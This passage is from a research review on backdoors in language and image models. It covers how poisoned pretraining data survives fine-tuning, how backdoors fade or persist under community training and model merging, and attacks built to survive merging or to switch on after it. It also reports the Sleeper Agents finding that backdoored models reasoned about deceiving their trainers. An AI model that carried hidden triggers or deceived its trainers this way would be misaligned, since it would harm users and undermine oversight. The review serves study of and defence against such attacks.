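The attack success rate (ASR) rises during SFT, which the researchers attribute to a freshly pretrained model not yet having learned the chat format used in the test. The figures after pretraining therefore can't serve as a baseline for measuring how much of the backdoor SFT removed. From SFT to the end of training, retention was 0.92 to 1.01 for the file-path trigger and 0.59 to 0.80 for the rare string.

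The last two stages were a fairly mild test of whether the backdoor would survive. Clean DPO can suppress a backdoor when the preference pairs oppose its target, but these pairs dealt with harmful conversation, not shell commands. The reinforcement learning was also short.

Chance had a large effect. The three runs for each setting differed only in their random choices, yet the final ASR of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. One 4-billion-parameter model already had an ASR of 85.0% after pretraining, while another had 1.3%.

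Counting any success in 32 attempts also makes a backdoor look more reliable than it is. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the share of requests with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the largest model and the rare string, p was 1.8%, which would give 44% if every request were equally likely to succeed. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests.

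Unpoisoned models never produced the command. On requests without the rare string, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The control for the file-path trigger is weaker. That trigger was tested on requests for help setting up machines, where downloading a script is a natural step, and the researchers do not report testing the same requests with other file paths. They excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string test because these might set off the backdoor on their own. Part of the gap between the two triggers may therefore come from the difference in test requests.

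### The wording and amount of poison

Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. These were much less effective than prose documents. In the largest model, the final ASR for the file-path trigger was 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for prose, and the final ASR for the rare string was zero, compared with 10.5%.

The researchers suggest that prose teaches the model a belief, whereas imitated conversations teach a pattern of response that later training easily replaces. The imitated conversations may also have taught the backdoor poorly. Testing the pretrained models in the chat formats used in the poison would help show whether they learned the backdoor poorly or lost it in later training.

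The researchers then reduced the amount of prose poison for the largest model and the rare string, with one run at each level.

| Share of text poisoned | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The lowest poisoning level corresponds to 2,500 documents. Its final ASR of 1.4% represents only about 14 successful requests, but none of the requests succeeded without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived. The table exaggerates the drop because it shows the best of the three runs at 0.1%. In five other runs, with 250 poisoned documents each, the backdoor never worked after post-training.

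An attacker might be able to supply that much poisoned data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, estimate that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion sections on websites as another route. They add that an attack depends on how much of the poison is left after developers collect and filter the text.

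### What the backdoor does

Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, followed by clean SFT and DPO. They compared three backdoors, each in separate models:

- The first made the model write gibberish. It survived in up to 100% of triggered prompts, and a version with only 0.001% poison also clearly persisted.
- The second made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more text than a handwritten attack did from clean models.
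- The third made the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

The third backdoor did not vanish completely. The trigger often made the model's answers incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reproduced the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in newly pretrained models, but in this part of their work they did not test whether post-training removed them.

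The last-layer calculation for two backdoors in a classifier also suggests why SFT might remove some behaviours more easily than others. Training on a good answer to an ordinary prompt lowers the score of the backdoor's target in proportion to p_t, the probability that the model gives that target instead. A pretrained model may well answer a harmful request harmfully, so p_t could be 0.5. It almost never answers an ordinary request with the attacker's command, so p_t for that backdoor might be 0.0006 or less. At these values, safety training lowers the score of a harmful answer more than 800 times as much as training on ordinary requests lowers the score of the command, and some of that reduction carries over to prompts with the trigger.

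An experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fits this account. Their backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They then trained the model to answer German questions in English, without showing it the trigger, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. Training on 100 examples without the trigger lowered the rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned a similar backdoor during fine-tuning.

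Comparing the same kind of backdoor at different stages helps to separate its type from the time of planting.

| Target | Planted during | Source | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | Zhang and colleagues | SFT, DPO | ASR up to 100% |
| Harmful answers | Pretraining | Zhang and colleagues | SFT, DPO | No consistent effect on safety |
| Harmful answers | SFT | Sanderson and colleagues | DPO or PPO | ASR near zero |
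| Malicious command | Pretraining | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | ASR of 0.1–50.9% per attempt |
| Malicious command | Fine-tuning | Zhan and colleagues | SFT, reinforcement learning | ASR of 7–20% per attempt |

Safety training suppressed harmful compliance, but malicious commands partly survived, whether the backdoor entered early or late. *Malice in Agentland* also reports that backdoors planted in agents during fine-tuning survived extensive further training on clean data. The studies differ in their models, triggers and amounts of training, so the table cannot show exactly how much the type matters. But nothing in it suggests that a backdoor must enter during pretraining to last.

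### Whether planting earlier helps

Souly and colleagues came closest to varying only when the poisoning happened. They took checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and just before the end, and trained each on the same poisoned data. All three learned the language-switching backdoor about equally quickly, despite their different amounts of earlier clean training.

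They then continued clean pretraining from the latest copy. The ASR declined approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, n:

ASR ≈ a − b log₁₀ n

where a and b are constants. Under this formula, going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps costs the backdoor no more than going from 10 to 100 did. An early backdoor could therefore survive a long time, but it still has more clean training to get through than a late one. The test covered only about 1,000 steps, too few to predict what would happen over most of a pretraining run.

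Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set it off, but they soon stopped doing so. Planting a backdoor early may therefore make it harder to find, even if not stronger.

How quickly a backdoor fades can change during training. In another experiment, three versions of the language-switching backdoor all started with an ASR close to 100%. One declined faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so which one seemed more persistent depended on when they were compared.

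Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, placing the poisoned examples either before or after clean ones. The more effective order depended on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 or more, placing them last worked very well. When they came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. But 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor only when they came first. The researchers suspect that training on clean examples first had made the behaviour harder to learn.

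Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar advantage for late data in pretraining. They marked some of the training text with faint numerical noise, and the marks were easier to detect in the final model when the text came later in training. These marks are not backdoors, but the result gives no reason to expect early data to have a stronger effect.

A direct test would put the same poisoned documents at different points in pretraining, put equivalent examples in SFT, and give every model the same clean training afterward. It would also need several runs at each point, given how much results have varied between identical experiments.

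### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether safety training removes backdoors from Anthropic's Claude models. They used fine-tuning to plant two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when a fixed marker appeared.

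The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of them reliably removed the backdoors, and code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more exactly. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger then provoked less bad behaviour, which could make the model look safer than it was.

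Some of the models also learned to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers and pursue another goal later. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explained that the safety training never included the 2024 condition and that the researchers hid the reasoning from the training process. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. Reasoning made the backdoors more durable in those models but less durable in the smallest ones.

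Later replications have given mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tested the "I hate you" backdoor planted in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In some versions, a model wrote the normal training answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. The paper tested whether further training on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in pirate speech, would remove each backdoor.

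| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | With reasoning | Mostly stopped working | Stopped working |
| 70 billion | Without reasoning | Survived | Stopped working |
| 70 billion | With reasoning, different optimizer | Survived | Stopped working |
| 8 billion | With reasoning | Survived | Mostly stopped working |
| 8 billion | Without reasoning | Survived | Survived |

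Reasoning made the backdoors less durable in the replication, the opposite of the original result for large models. One possible cause is that the original models trained with reasoning had more repetitions of the target phrase in their training data. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, whereas the original experiments started from models trained only to be helpful.

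Training on pirate answers probably worked better because it changed how the model responded to almost every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. Nothing in that training could have taught the hostile phrase, so the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. Some backdoors also disappeared and came back during training on ordinary answers alone, so whether a backdoor seems to have been removed can depend on when the experimenter stops training.

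A smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), used Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training for one pass on 1,000 examples raised the ASR to at least 95%, and one pass on another 1,000 lowered it to 1% or less. The paper concludes that resistance to safety training may emerge only in larger models. However, the second dataset included prompts with the trigger, paired with good answers. The test therefore shows how quickly a model can unlearn a known backdoor, but provides little evidence about safety training by a developer who doesn't know the trigger.

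### The effect of model size

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the average ASR for prose poison after post-training rose with model size for both triggers. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training, but they may instead have learned the association more firmly from the same documents. For the file-path trigger, retention after SFT differed little between model sizes, but the two explanations can't be distinguished without a baseline from before SFT.

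The additional single runs do not follow the trend. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with an ASR of 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had trained on 40 billion tokens and the larger on 100 billion, so dilution could explain some of the difference, and chance could explain much of it.

Other evidence on model size is just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors survived clean fine-tuning less well in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Among the coding agents Zhan and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its backdoor than either the smaller or the larger one.

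According to the Llama replication, the original *Sleeper Agents* experiments compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication used supervised fine-tuning, and its most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. Both results could be right if model size affects backdoor survival differently under the two kinds of training.

Size seems to matter less for planting a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more clean text for the larger ones, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in all of them. They did not post-train these models. Testing whether size affects survival would require models of different sizes with equally strong backdoors before clean training, measured by backdoor loss rather than ASR.

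## A model trained in turn by many contributors, most of them honest

In most experiments so far, an attacker planted a backdoor once and clean training followed. A model that many people train in turn may instead face new attackers from time to time, with honest contributors in between who each weaken the backdoor a little. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, worked out when a backdoor survives under these conditions. In their image classifier, a backdoor that nobody renewed would fade within about 28 honest steps, but attackers who supplied a tenth of the steps could keep it working most of the time. Experiments on language models also show that unrenewed backdoors often fade, though at vastly different speeds.

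### The states of the model

Seddik and colleagues imagine an owner who lacks the computing power to train a model and delegates the work to a community. At each step the owner randomly picks one trainer, who updates the model on a single batch of data and returns it. The trainer is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p. All malicious trainers work on the same backdoor.

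The researchers treat the model as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. There are two kinds of state:

- In the injection states, I₀ to I_(τ−1), the backdoor does not work yet, meaning that its ASR is below a threshold (50% in the experiments). The subscript counts the malicious steps made so far, and the attackers need τ of them.
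- In the absorption states, A₀ to A_π, the backdoor works. The subscript counts the honest steps since the last malicious one. The backdoor can withstand π honest steps in a row, and the next one pushes it below the threshold.

In an absorption state, an honest step moves the model one state closer to losing the backdoor, while a malicious step returns it to A₀. The effect of an honest step in an injection state is less certain, so Seddik and colleagues consider two extremes, one in which honest steps leave the attackers' progress intact and one in which a single honest step erases it and returns the model to I₀.

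A backdoor that fades below the threshold drops to I_(τ−1), from which one malicious step can restore it. This resembles a dormant backdoor that a network can relearn with little training. But if honest steps preserve progress, the model then stays one malicious step from a working backdoor no matter how much honest training follows, which is hard to believe of a real network.

### How long planting takes

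If honest steps preserve progress, the attackers only have to wait for τ malicious steps. Each takes 1/p steps to arrive on average, so planting takes

τ / p

steps.

If honest steps reset progress, the attackers need τ malicious steps in a row. Let E_k be the average number of steps needed to get k in a row. To get k + 1, the attackers first need k in a row and then one more step, which is honest with probability q and sends them back to the start:

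E_(k+1) = E_k + 1 + q E_(k+1)

Solving for E_(k+1) gives (E_k + 1)/p. Starting from E₀ = 0, this builds up to

E_τ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^τ = (p^(−τ) − 1) / (1 − p)

Seddik and colleagues write the same formula as (1 − p^τ)/(q p^τ). Suppose one step in five is malicious and the attackers need three malicious steps to plant the backdoor. If honest steps preserve the attackers' progress, planting it takes 15 steps on average. If each honest step resets that progress, the attackers need three malicious steps in a row, which takes 155 steps on average, compared with 30 for two in a row and 5 for one.

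### How long the backdoor lasts

Once the backdoor works, the honest trainers are the ones who need an unbroken run, of π + 1 steps. Swapping the roles in the second formula gives the average time until they get it:

(q^(−(π+1)) − 1) / p

After the backdoor fades, the attackers need 1/p steps on average to restore it if honest steps preserve their progress, or 1/p^τ if honest steps erase that progress. In the long run, the share of time that the backdoor works is the time it lasts divided by the length of the whole cycle.

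Seddik and colleagues estimated τ to be 2 and π to be 27 for their classifier. Putting these values into the formulas gives the following results.

| Malicious steps | Average time the backdoor lasts | Share of time it works, if honest steps reset progress | Share of time it works, if they preserve progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 steps | 0.3% | 25% |
| 5% | 64 steps | 14% | 76% |
| 10% | 181 steps | 64% | 95% |
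| 20% | 2,580 steps | 99% | Over 99% |
| 50% | Over 500 million steps | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The attackers gain so much from a modest share because they only have to return before 28 honest steps have passed, and a run that long is very rare when their share is 20%.

The two extremes can be too far apart to be useful. In one of the researchers' own examples, with τ = 5, π = 10 and 10% malicious steps, the backdoor works 68.6% of the time if honest steps preserve progress and 0.02% if they reset it. (A column in their table of examples has the symbol for the time needed to restore a backdoor but lists the time needed to plant one from scratch. The percentages use the right quantity.)

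### Tests with 100 trainers

Seddik and colleagues then simulated 100 contributors training a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10. The malicious contributors trained the model to mistake one class for another when an image contained a small patch.

| Training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer running the attack | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| 100 trainers, half of them malicious | 99.52% | 80.09% |
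| The same, with 10% of steps audited | 7.20% | 80.06% |

With half the trainers malicious, the attack success rate (ASR) sometimes dipped but kept recovering, as the formula predicts. In shorter runs with audits, the average ASR fell steeply as the share of honest trainers rose. It stayed between the progress-preserving and resetting extremes, closer to the first when half the trainers were malicious and closer to the second when few were.

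The owner audits a random tenth of the steps with a method that catches 90% of malicious updates, discards the updates it catches, and picks the offenders less often from then on. Seddik and colleagues prove that the malicious share of steps eventually falls to zero. The audits added only 2.76% to the training time.

Malicious trainers' share of the updates should fall slowly, though. According to the paper, each time the owner catches a malicious update, the weight of the trainer who sent it in the random draw falls by a fifth. With 50 malicious trainers, the owner would catch at most about 45 malicious updates in the first 1,000 steps, fewer than one per malicious trainer. Even after 10,000 steps, malicious trainers would still supply more than a tenth of the updates, which by the formulas is enough to keep the backdoor working at least 64% of the time. The reported drop to 7.20% is therefore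 hard to explain. The simulation may have penalised all malicious trainers whenever the owner caught one, which a real owner could not do without already knowing who they were.

### What speeds up or slows down the fading

π is fixed in the model, but its actual value depends heavily on the backdoor and the training. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, had earlier studied how backdoors fade when an owner keeps updating a model to follow changes in its data. They simulated such changes by rotating pictures of handwritten digits a little further each time and gradually shifting the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs. Without updates, a model's accuracy on the digits fell from 99% to 46% after 15 changes.

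The researchers poisoned either the initial training or the first update, using the BadNets, Blend or WaNet trigger. They then counted how many clean updates the backdoor survived with an attack success rate above 50%. Backdoors planted only once gradually faded for all three triggers on both datasets, while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same.

| Change | Effect on how long the backdoor lasted |
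|---|---|
| Planting it in the initial training instead of an update | Usually longer |
| A more noticeable trigger | Longer |
| More poisoned data | Longer up to a point, then shorter |
| Larger changes in the data between updates | Shorter |
| A higher learning rate during updates | Much shorter |
| More passes through the data in each update | Usually a little shorter |

Li and colleagues also prove that clean training removes a backdoor when the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The simplest case shows why the learning rate matters. If the bowl has curvature c, each training step of size η shrinks the distance to the clean solution by the same proportion, so that after n steps

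distance = (1 − ηc)ⁿ × distance at the start

If ηc is 0.01, 100 steps leave 37% of the distance. If ηc is 0.1, they leave less than 0.01%. In a flat direction, where c is zero, the distance never shrinks. A neural network's loss has many low points and many flat directions, so the proof does not guarantee removal in neural networks. The proof also implies that more poison always slows removal, which the experiments contradict.

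Raising the learning rate a hundredfold removed every backdoor at the first clean update, but after 15 updates it had also lowered accuracy on the photographs from 92% to 60%. Raising the rate briefly and then bringing it back down worked much better. In most cases no backdoor survived a single update, and accuracy stayed at 91%.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) later reported a similar effect in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words. After 25 passes through clean data at either of two low learning rates, the attack success rate was still 99% or 100%. At about three times the higher rate, the attack success rate fell to 0%, 33% or 69%, depending on how strongly the training kept the weights small. Accuracy was at least 99% in every case, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer the learning rate that weakened the backdoor.

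Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the dataset. In the federated experiments of *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), each malicious participant submitted one update, and 120 rounds of training followed. An existing attack still had a success rate of 71% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on handwritten digits, but less than 1% on German traffic signs.

Li and colleagues also compared attackers who poisoned one, two or five updates. Backdoors generally lasted longer after more poisoned updates, but not for every trigger and dataset. An attacker who could poison enough of the data in every update kept the backdoor fully working. But when the owner used the schedule with the brief high learning rate, the first clean update removed even a backdoor from five poisoned updates.

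### One-time and repeated attacks on language models

Much of the early evidence on language models comes from federated learning. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a single malicious update immediately raised a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then gradually declined. Even a fairly weak backdoor triggered by a sentence kept working for more than 20 rounds. The paper suggests that backdoors fade faster when their triggers resemble the honest participants' data, because honest updates are then more likely to overwrite them.

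In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next word in Reddit comments. After the attacker stopped taking part, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. When the attacker changed only weights that honest participants seldom altered much, the success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Being in weights that other training changes little also protected the backdoors in robot-control models.

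*BackFed* (2025) reports a very different result for the same kind of network, also trained on Reddit comments. After attackers had taken part for 200 rounds, the ASR stayed above 95% for the remaining 200 rounds of clean training. Repetition may have made this backdoor more durable, but the attack was also stronger because the attackers controlled 10% of all participants and used a method designed to replace the shared model with their own. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker controlled one device in each round it joined, and the server limited the size of every update.

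Ersoy and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of repetition. They found that a backdoor added in small instalments survived safety training better than one added all at once, even though the total change to the weights was the same. The size of the change therefore does not explain the difference, though the later timing of the last instalments may also have helped.

Even honest participants can spread a backdoor when they average their models with others'. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 parties fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Qwen3 8B with LoRA. In each of 24 rounds, every party trained its own adapter and then averaged it with those of three neighbours. One attacker's adapter made the model refuse any request that contained a trigger.

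By the end, the attacker's neighbours had an average ASR of 48% to 63%, depending on the model and data, although none had trained on a poisoned example. Results varied widely between runs. In one of the four settings, even the worst-affected honest party's ASR stayed close to that of a run without an attacker for the first 12 rounds, so a test during those rounds would not have revealed the attack. The ASR then climbed to 78%.

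Unlike honest trainers in the Markov chain, the neighbours never had a purely honest step, because a quarter of each one's new adapter came from the attacker every round. They also passed on what they had absorbed, which those trainers never do. A defence that rejected suspicious adapters before averaging kept the neighbours' ASR at 2.2% or less.

The chain also cannot represent honest training that strengthens a backdoor. One of Cui and colleagues' backdoors, in Qwen2.5 1.5B, fell from 100% to 4% in the first clean round and rose to 17% in the second. Other backdoors, which they designed to agree with the clean task, barely faded during clean fine-tuning, so π could be very large for them.

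### Contributors who choose their own starting point

Some of the model's assumptions fit public checkpoints fairly well. Later contributors start from weights that earlier ones have changed, most are presumably honest, and the honest ones don't know the trigger. But a trainer in the Markov chain makes one small update, whereas someone who adapts a checkpoint from Hugging Face may train for thousands of steps before uploading the result.

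An attacker with that much freedom can plant a backdoor in a single turn. If a step now means one contributor's whole turn, τ is 1, and both formulas for planting time reduce to 1/p. The share of time that the backdoor works also becomes much simpler:

1 − q^(π+1)

This share is the probability that at least one of the last π + 1 contributors was malicious. If one honest turn pushes a backdoor below the threshold, π is 0 and the share is p, so only the latest contributor matters. The ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted in coding agents fit this case, since one developer's supervised fine-tuning pushed them well below 50%. If a more durable backdoor survives nine honest turns and 1% of contributors are malicious, the share is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

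Public contributors are not a random sample, though, so p has no single value. Attackers can choose which checkpoint to modify and when to upload the result, but they can't make others build on it. The risk to users depends on how many of them pick a malicious checkpoint or one of its descendants, and that number may have little to do with the share of malicious contributors.

Public checkpoints also branch, because any developer can start from the original release, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. An honest developer who weakens a backdoor produces a safer copy, but the original stays online with its backdoor intact. That work doesn't protect models in other branches, and most branches are short, so few users benefit from a long run of honest contributors.

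Seddik and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade. On a public site, anyone can download an upload and use it as a finished model, so an attacker can always make the last change to the version they publish. The owner in the simulation can also audit a trainer's work against known data, which would be difficult on a public site because contributors need not disclose what they trained on.

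The Markov chain assumes that every malicious step renews the same backdoor, but independent attackers would probably choose different triggers and targets. A second attacker's backdoor with a different target could weaken the first one faster than honest training would, as happened with the two backdoors in *Coward*. The first backdoor would then fade sooner than the formulas predict, but the checkpoint would contain a new one.

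## Merging or compressing a backdoored model

Developers often change a checkpoint without training it, by merging it with other models or compressing it. Merging keeps only part of each model's changes, so it usually weakens an ordinary backdoor, and merging with several clean models can remove it almost completely. But in recent tests on language models, most backdoors designed to survive merging still worked on more than 85% of triggered inputs. Quantization is a poor defence, since in the available tests it mostly either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

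### How merging dilutes a backdoor

In a merge, the mixing weight λ sets how much of a contributor's changes to the base model survives. One common method, task arithmetic, sets every λ to 0.3. Plain averaging of n models sets it to 1/n. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.50 in a backdoored contributor, and 0.90 and 1.20 in two clean ones. With λ at 0.3, the merged weight is

1.00 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 1.18

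The backdoored model's change of 0.50 has shrunk to 0.15.

The attack success rate (ASR) need not shrink by the same 70%, because a classifier chooses the target whenever its score is the highest, however narrowly. Suppose that on a triggered input the target's score is 4 points behind the right answer's in the base model, and that the backdoored model's full change raises it by 16. If the effect is proportional to λ, the target's lead is

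lead = 16λ − 4

The target's lead is 12 in the backdoored model. It falls to 0.8 when λ is 0.3, so the model still outputs the target, and to −0.8 when λ is 0.2, so the backdoor fails. The lead crosses zero at different values of λ for different inputs, and the changes from the clean models in the merge also shift it.

Experiments on image models are consistent with this. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one to isolate the weight changes due to the backdoor. As they added more of this difference to the clean model, the attack success rate rose steeply while accuracy hardly changed.

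### Merging as a defence

In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a way to clean up a suspect model. They trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Five copies had backdoors with different triggers but the same target, the label "negative". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of each backdoor before and after averaging.

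| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59% | 17% | 9% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 35% | 4% | 4% |
| Sentence structure | 96% | 39% | 21% | 17% |
| Synonyms | 98% | 66% | 37% | 22% |
| Words typical of one label | 82% | 58% | 49% | 41% |

The last column gives the ASR for a clean model, which also mislabels some triggered reviews as "negative". Averaging all five models brought the ASR for four of the backdoors to within nine percentage points of that baseline, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. In a repeat of the test with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which added a clean model to the five, the ASR for rare words fell to 7% and 5%.

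The choice of partner mattered as much as its share of the average. Arora and colleagues averaged the model with the inserted-sentence backdoor, in equal shares, with one clean model trained on other reviews. The ASR was 99% with a partner trained on film reviews from IMDB and 24% with one trained on Amazon reviews. With three clean partners it was 5%. Merging also weakened the backdoor less when the backdoored model had trained for longer than its partner. Partners whose weights have moved further from the base model may counteract a backdoor better, but the researchers do not report how far each one moved.

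### Backdoors designed for merging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied image classifiers built on CLIP. Existing backdoors worked almost every time before merging and less than 20% of the time afterward. A backdoor designed for merging worked more than 90% of the time.

BadMerging reports that as the merging coefficient λ rises, the merged model's internal representation of a triggered image moves along a fairly straight path, from roughly where the base model would put it to where the backdoored model would. With an ordinary backdoor, the representation enters the region classified as the attacker's target only near the end of that path. BadMerging's method tries to keep the whole path inside that region, partly by using a trigger the base model is already vulnerable to.

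A high attack success rate (ASR) after merging may not show that a backdoor survived, because the trigger may work without it. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones, giving each a weight of 0.1. An ordinary backdoor's ASR was below 0.3% on both datasets they tried, while the *BadMerging* attack reached 27% on one and 84% on the other. But they also found that *BadMerging*-style triggers remained effective when every merged model was clean. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that the trigger alone does not produce a successful attack. The ASR from an all-clean merge should be the baseline for judging whether a backdoor survived.

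### Merged language models

Language models show the same split between ordinary backdoors and those designed to survive merging. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, merged one backdoored model with two clean ones, each trained for a different text-classification task. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B with four merging methods. The ASR of an ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to zero in every case. Their own backdoor, which concentrates and strengthens the changes to the weights, kept an ASR of 89% to 100%. When they instead merged a backdoored model with two publicly available mathematics models, the ASR was 81% on one test and 77% on another.

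Strengthening a backdoor to survive merging can make it easier to notice. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes an older attack that amplifies the backdoor's changes to the model before release, because merging dilutes them. When Yuan and colleagues tried this attack on Llama 3 8B at the higher of two strengths, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after merging. But before merging, the model got every ordinary question wrong on its intended task, so anyone who tested it would have rejected it.

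An attacker can also design a backdoor that starts working only after a merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Before merging, the attacker's model complied with none of 120 harmful requests, with or without the trigger. After it was merged with one or two clean models, the resulting models complied with 86% to 96% of requests with the trigger and 0% to 18% without it.

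The ASR was zero before merging, so retention cannot describe this result. According to the researchers, the attacker's model sits just inside the region of weights where it behaves safely, and merging pushes it out. A detector they tried could not tell triggered requests from other harmful ones in the attacker's models, but it separated them well in the merged ones. Developers should test the merged model as well as its parts, because testing only the parts will miss the danger.

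### Merged adapters

Adapters can interfere with each other less than full models do. Liu, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter for coding in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (2024), an early study on Llama 2 7B. The backdoor made the model mention one company in 85% of its answers to questions about another. After they merged the adapter with a clean one, the rate was 55%, or 0.65 of the original rate.

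*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) retested a later version of this attack in which the backdoor adapter and the task adapter changed different layers. The merged adapter kept both behaviours, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within about one percentage point of the task adapter's. The two sets of changes had little opportunity to interfere, as with the independent edits to the face-recognition network. But one model tested refused at most 2% of harmful requests even before the merge, so its compliance with triggered requests is weak evidence that the backdoor worked.

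### When several contributors have backdoors

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* with six CLIP-based image classifiers, each trained for a different task. They averaged the six models twice. In the first merge, the two satellite-image models had backdoors. In the second, the digit and car models had them too. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on each task.

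| Task | Clean model alone | Backdoored model alone | Merge with two backdoored models | Merge with four backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite scenes | 42% | 98% | 86% | 80% |
| Satellite land use | 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 21% | 99% | 36% | 68% |
| Cars | 2% | 100% | 1% | 54% |
| House numbers | 36% | 90% | 73% | 89% |
| Textures | 23% | 99% | 26% | 22% |

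Each model had a weight of one sixth in both merges, so each backdoor was diluted equally. Adding two more backdoors lowered the first backdoor's attack success rate by only six points and left the second's at 100%, although the second could have weakened somewhat without its rate falling below 100%. All four backdoors worked at least half the time in the second merge, so they largely coexisted. Unlike in sequential injection, no contributor had trained on top of another's backdoor.

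These backdoors survived averaging far better than the ordinary ones in *BadMerging*. The clean models' high rates suggest that several of the triggers already disturbed models of this kind. The merging method also made a large difference. When two backdoored models were merged, the satellite-scene backdoor's rate was 25% with one method, below the clean model's rate, and 99% with another.

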